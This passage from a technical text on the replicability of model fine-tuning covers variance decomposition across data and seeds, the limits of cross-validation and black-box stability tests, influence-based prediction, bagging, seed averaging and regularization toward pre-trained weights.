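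Counting failures avoids the assumption of normality but takes more runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but at most five of those pairs can be chosen without reusing a run. If none of m independent pairs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on ρ solves (1 − ρ)ᵐ = 0.05 and is about 3/m for large m. For five pairs, the exact limit is 45%. Showing that ρ is at most 5% takes 59 independent pairs without a failure, or 118 runs, which would need 708,000 examples if every run used fresh data.

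These calculations treat the runs as independent draws. Retraining on parts of one dataset adds an error that more runs cannot remove.

### Separating the effects of data and seed

To find out whether the data or the seed causes the spread, a team can cross the two:

1. Draw five random halves of the training set and choose five seeds.
2. Train a model on every combination, 25 in total, with the same number of updates.
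3. Test all the models on the same questions.
4. Calculate the average score for each half and for each seed.

For a halves and b seeds, let R be the sum of squares that remains after subtracting the half and seed averages from each score and adding back the overall average. The three components of the variance are then

V(interaction) ≈ R / ((a − 1)(b − 1)),
V(data) ≈ variance of the half averages − V(interaction)/b,
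V(seed) ≈ variance of the seed averages − V(interaction)/a.

All three estimates include some test-set noise, which the team can reduce with a larger test set or subtract with Jordan's method. An estimate can be negative if the true component is small.

Suppose the variance components are 0.09 for the data, 0.04 for the seed and 0.12 for their interaction, in squared percentage points. Two teams with separate seeds then have σ = 0.5 and, for a one-point tolerance, ρ = 16%. If they share a seed, V(seed) cancels and ρ falls to 12%.

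With five halves and five seeds, the individual components remain very uncertain. If the team only needs the total, it should use a new half and a new seed in each of the 25 runs. This lowers the relative standard error of σ to about 14%, not counting the error from using only one dataset.

### What cross-validation estimates

Many teams already retrain their models for k-fold cross-validation. The average score across folds estimates how well the training procedure performs with a slightly smaller training set, but it provides little information about how a particular model differs from that average.

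Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary least squares with fixed inputs and normally distributed noise of constant variance, the cross-validation score contains no information about whether a particular fitted model came out better or worse than usual. The score depends only on the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values. The model's true error depends only on its estimated coefficients, which are independent of the residuals. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same inputs but new labels would therefore estimate the first model's error equally well. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuned networks.

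The spread between folds does not directly measure replicability. In ten-fold cross-validation with 6,000 examples, any two training sets share 4,800 of their 5,400 examples, so the models are more alike than models trained on newly drawn data would be. Each model is also tested on only 600 questions, which at 80% accuracy adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points to its score.

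Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that a single cross-validation run cannot give an unbiased estimate of its own variance for all distributions. Let each fold have m of the n examples. By symmetry, the losses on the test examples have only three different variances and covariances:

- s², the variance of a single loss,
- u, the covariance of two losses in the same fold,
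- g, the covariance of two losses in different folds.

The variance of the average is therefore

s²/n + (m − 1)u/n + (n − m)g/n.

Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation would have to be a weighted sum of products of losses. But the expected value of each product contains μ², the square of the mean loss. For μ² to cancel, the weights on the three kinds of product must sum to 0, but to match the variance formula they must sum to (1 + m − 1 + n − m)/n = 1. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because the dataset is the same.

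The same analysis applies to replicability. Two test examples in the same fold share a model but are otherwise independent, so u is exactly the variance of the population risk across training sets of size n − m. One cross-validation run gives unbiased estimates of s² − u and u − g, but not of u. If g is positive, the spread between folds underestimates u, even after correcting for test noise. In experiments with linear regression on data with outliers, g contributed about as much as s² to the variance of the cross-validation score, even with 20 examples per parameter.

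Biased estimates can still be useful. Bates and colleagues simulated a logistic regression with 90 examples and 1,000 features, where standard 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. They propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside many subsets to estimate the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate. In their experiments, its intervals came much closer to the intended coverage, but it needs many more training runs. The intervals are for one model's error, so they don't give ρ.

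### Why no test can certify stability from one dataset

All of these methods can miss a rare example that matters. Suppose training collapses whenever the training set contains a certain phrase, which appears in 0.0116% of sentence pairs. Half of all training sets of 6,000 examples contain it, so two teams disagree half the time. A team whose dataset lacks the phrase will see perfect replicability however often it splits, bootstraps or removes examples.

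Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, extended this kind of example to a general limit on black-box tests of stability. They call a procedure stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, removing one training example changes the prediction for a new input by no more than a chosen amount. A black-box test can run the procedure any number of times, on real or invented data, but cannot inspect its code. The probability that the test certifies an unstable procedure as stable must be at most α, whatever the procedure and the data distribution.

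Let N be the number of labelled examples available, n the training size of interest, and δ* the true probability of a large change. For a stable procedure, the probability that the test certifies it is at most

α × ( (1 − δ*)/(1 − δ) )^{N/n}.

With N = n, α = 5% and δ = 10%, a procedure whose predictions never change passes at most 5.6% of the time, barely above the 5% allowed for an unstable one. To pass at least 80% of the time, it needs N to be about 27 times n, which is 162,000 examples for n = 6,000. A simple test reaches this limit by dividing the data into disjoint sets, removing one example from each, and counting large changes in predictions. More elaborate resampling cannot do better in this range.

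The proof changes the procedure so that it becomes unstable when a particular unseen value appears in its training data, so the proof requires infinitely many possible inputs and labels. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends it to finite sets of inputs and labels and to limited computing time. A test can make up for missing data only if it has enough computing time to try essentially all possible values, which is feasible for three labels but not for all possible sentence pairs. When there are few labels but too many inputs to try, the paper's limit depends on the number of unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones, which leaves open whether cheap unlabelled text could improve a test. The paper also shows that a test needs enough computing time for many training runs at size n, however much data it has.

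The average risk E[f] is equally hard to certify. A test set can show that the model in hand has a low risk, but *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) proves that showing the same for the procedure again requires N to be many times n. For example, with two equally common labels and N = n + 1, a test with a 5% error limit has only about a 10% chance of certifying that a perfect procedure does better than guessing.

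Assuming stability removes the difficulty of certifying the average risk from one dataset only if the assumption is strong. Let β be the root-mean-square change in loss at a new test point when one training example is removed. Luo and Barber show that for deterministic procedures the standard deviation of the risk is at most √n β. If β is much smaller than 1/√n, different training sets lead to nearly the same risk, so testing one model is enough. But for losses between 0 and 1, if the test must also allow for procedures with β as large as 2/√n, certifying the average risk is as hard as with no stability assumption. At n = 6,000, 2/√n is 0.026, while using the √n β bound to keep the standard deviation within one percentage point requires β ≤ 0.00013.

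These theorems leave several possibilities open:

- A team can test stability at a much smaller training size. With 6,000 examples, it can test training on 200.
- It can use what it knows about the procedure. For a regularized linear layer on a frozen network, a proof replaces the test.
- It can show that a procedure is unstable. If a stable procedure would produce a large change at most 5% of the time, observing one in a single planned comparison is evidence against stability at the 5% level.
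- It can estimate stability without a guarantee. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári point out that a finite sample is enough to estimate average notions such as hypothesis stability, but not uniform stability.

### Predicting retraining from the influence of each example

Influence methods estimate how a model would change if it were trained on a different subset of the data, without training on every subset. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced one such method, datamodels, in 2022. They trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which training examples were in the subset. The predictions agreed well with actual retraining on subsets not used in the fit.

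Later methods replace most of the retraining with calculations from gradients. One of them, TRAK (2023), needs only a few trained models. The TRAK paper tested the method on several models, including a fine-tuned BERT, by checking whether it ranked random training subsets in the same order as retraining did.

A linear formula leads directly to a variance. Suppose that

f(S) = E[f] + a(z₁) + … + a(zₙ),

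where a(z) is the influence of an example z on the population risk, with mean zero over D. The terms are independent, so

Var(f) = n Var(a),

and the difference between two teams' risks has twice this variance. If the influences have a standard deviation of 0.005 percentage points and n = 6,000, the risk has a standard deviation of 0.39 points. For a one-point tolerance, ρ is about 7%, assuming a shared seed and roughly normal risks.

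To apply this, a team would average each training example's predicted effect over all test questions, then sum the squares of these averages. Averaging first matters because an example may improve some answers and worsen others. Errors in the predicted effects also inflate the sum. With R runs on random halves and noise of variance t in each run's score, a least-squares fit adds about nt/R to the estimated variance, so R must be in the thousands for n = 6,000. A few dozen runs on random halves are enough to estimate the total variance alone.

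Influence estimates are more useful for finding the cause of the spread. The standard deviation is also 0.39 points if 60 of the 6,000 examples have influences of 0.05 points each and the rest have almost none. In that case, the team might lower the spread by checking the labels of examples like those 60. The linear formula fails when examples interact, for instance if a run collapses only when several difficult examples are in the same training set. Measured influences can't bound c either, since a more influential example may be missing from the dataset.

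### Averaging models trained on different subsets

Bagging averages models trained on random subsets ("bags") of the data. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) proves that this stabilizes any procedure whose predictions stay within a fixed range, however unstable the procedure.

The proof is short if each bag includes each example independently with probability p and the number of bags is infinite. Let G be the prediction for a fixed input by a model trained on a random bag, with values between 0 and 1, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the bag contains example i and 0 otherwise. Removing example i from the dataset changes the average prediction by

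Cov(G, Iᵢ)/(1 − p).

Because the Iᵢ are independent, each can account for only its own share of the variance of G. In total,

Σᵢ Cov(G, Iᵢ)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ Var(G) ≤ 1/4.

The squared changes from removing each example therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)). *Stability via resampling* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) proves nearly the same bound for bags of fixed size and extends it to outputs such as vectors and functions. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee from removing one example to removing several.

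With 6,000 examples and p = 1/2, removing a random example changes a prediction by at most 0.0065 in root mean square. This bound is useful for individual predictions but not for replicability. For the absolute-error loss, the Efron–Stein inequality converts it into a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which is true of any quantity between 0 and 1. More data does not improve this limit, because the per-example guarantee shrinks only as 1/√n.

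Smaller bags give a stronger guarantee. With 60 examples per bag, the standard deviation is at most 5 points, and lowering that limit to 0.36 would take about 1.2 million examples in total. But a model fine-tuned on 60 examples may perform poorly. Soloff and colleagues show that their stability bound is optimal up to a constant, so a much better guarantee has to use some property of the base procedure.

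Bagging can help much more than the worst case suggests. In a simulation by Soloff and colleagues with 500 examples and 200 features, removing one example often changed the predictions of ordinary logistic regression far more than those of the bagged version. The guarantee applies to averaged predictions, such as probabilities. If the team converts these to labels, a small change near the decision boundary can still change the label.

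Bagging with B bags requires B training runs, and each prediction requires running B models unless they share most of their weights. If the network is frozen, the team can compute the features once and train only the final layers. In Fu and colleagues' head-tuning experiments, averaging 50 such layers lowered the standard deviation across seeds by about a third, but all 50 were trained on the same data.

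### Averaging over seeds and restarting failed runs

Averaging over seeds reduces only the part of the variance that depends on the seed. If a team reports the mean score of B runs on one training set, the variance of that mean is

V(data) + ( V(seed) + V(interaction) )/B.

With the components from the earlier example, averaging the score over five seeds lowers its variance from 0.25 to 0.122 and ρ from 16% to about 4%. Even with infinitely many seeds, the variance of 0.09 from the data leaves ρ at about 2%. Averaging makes the reported score more replicable, but not any single model the team then uses. To improve the model, the team has to average the predictions of the B models, which multiplies the compute needed for each prediction as well as for training. The formula is then only a guide, because the risk of an averaged prediction is not the average of the models' risks.

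Collapsed runs take less compute to deal with. A team can check each run on validation data and restart any that collapsed with another seed. If a third of runs collapse regardless of the training set, the team needs 1.5 runs on average to get one that doesn't collapse, and restarting removes nearly all the disagreements that collapse causes. Restarting doesn't help if the training set makes every seed fail.

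### Staying closer to the pre-trained weights

A stronger penalty on moving away from the pre-trained weights limits how much any training example can change the model. For a convex loss, doubling λ halves the bound on c and reduces the number of examples the guarantee requires to a quarter. A stronger penalty needs no extra training runs, but it can lower accuracy. In the film-review experiment by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, a moderate penalty slightly raised accuracy, while the strongest lowered it by 2.3 points. The strongest penalty also reduced how far the weights moved to about a ninth. This suggests that performance would vary less across training sets, but does not prove it for a non-convex loss.

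A team can check this on its own data by training on the same random halves with several values of λ and comparing the average accuracy and the spread. It needs both because a very large λ makes the spread almost zero by returning the pre-trained model. Ten halves at each of four values take 40 runs, and ten runs per value will clearly show only differences in spread of about a factor of two or more.
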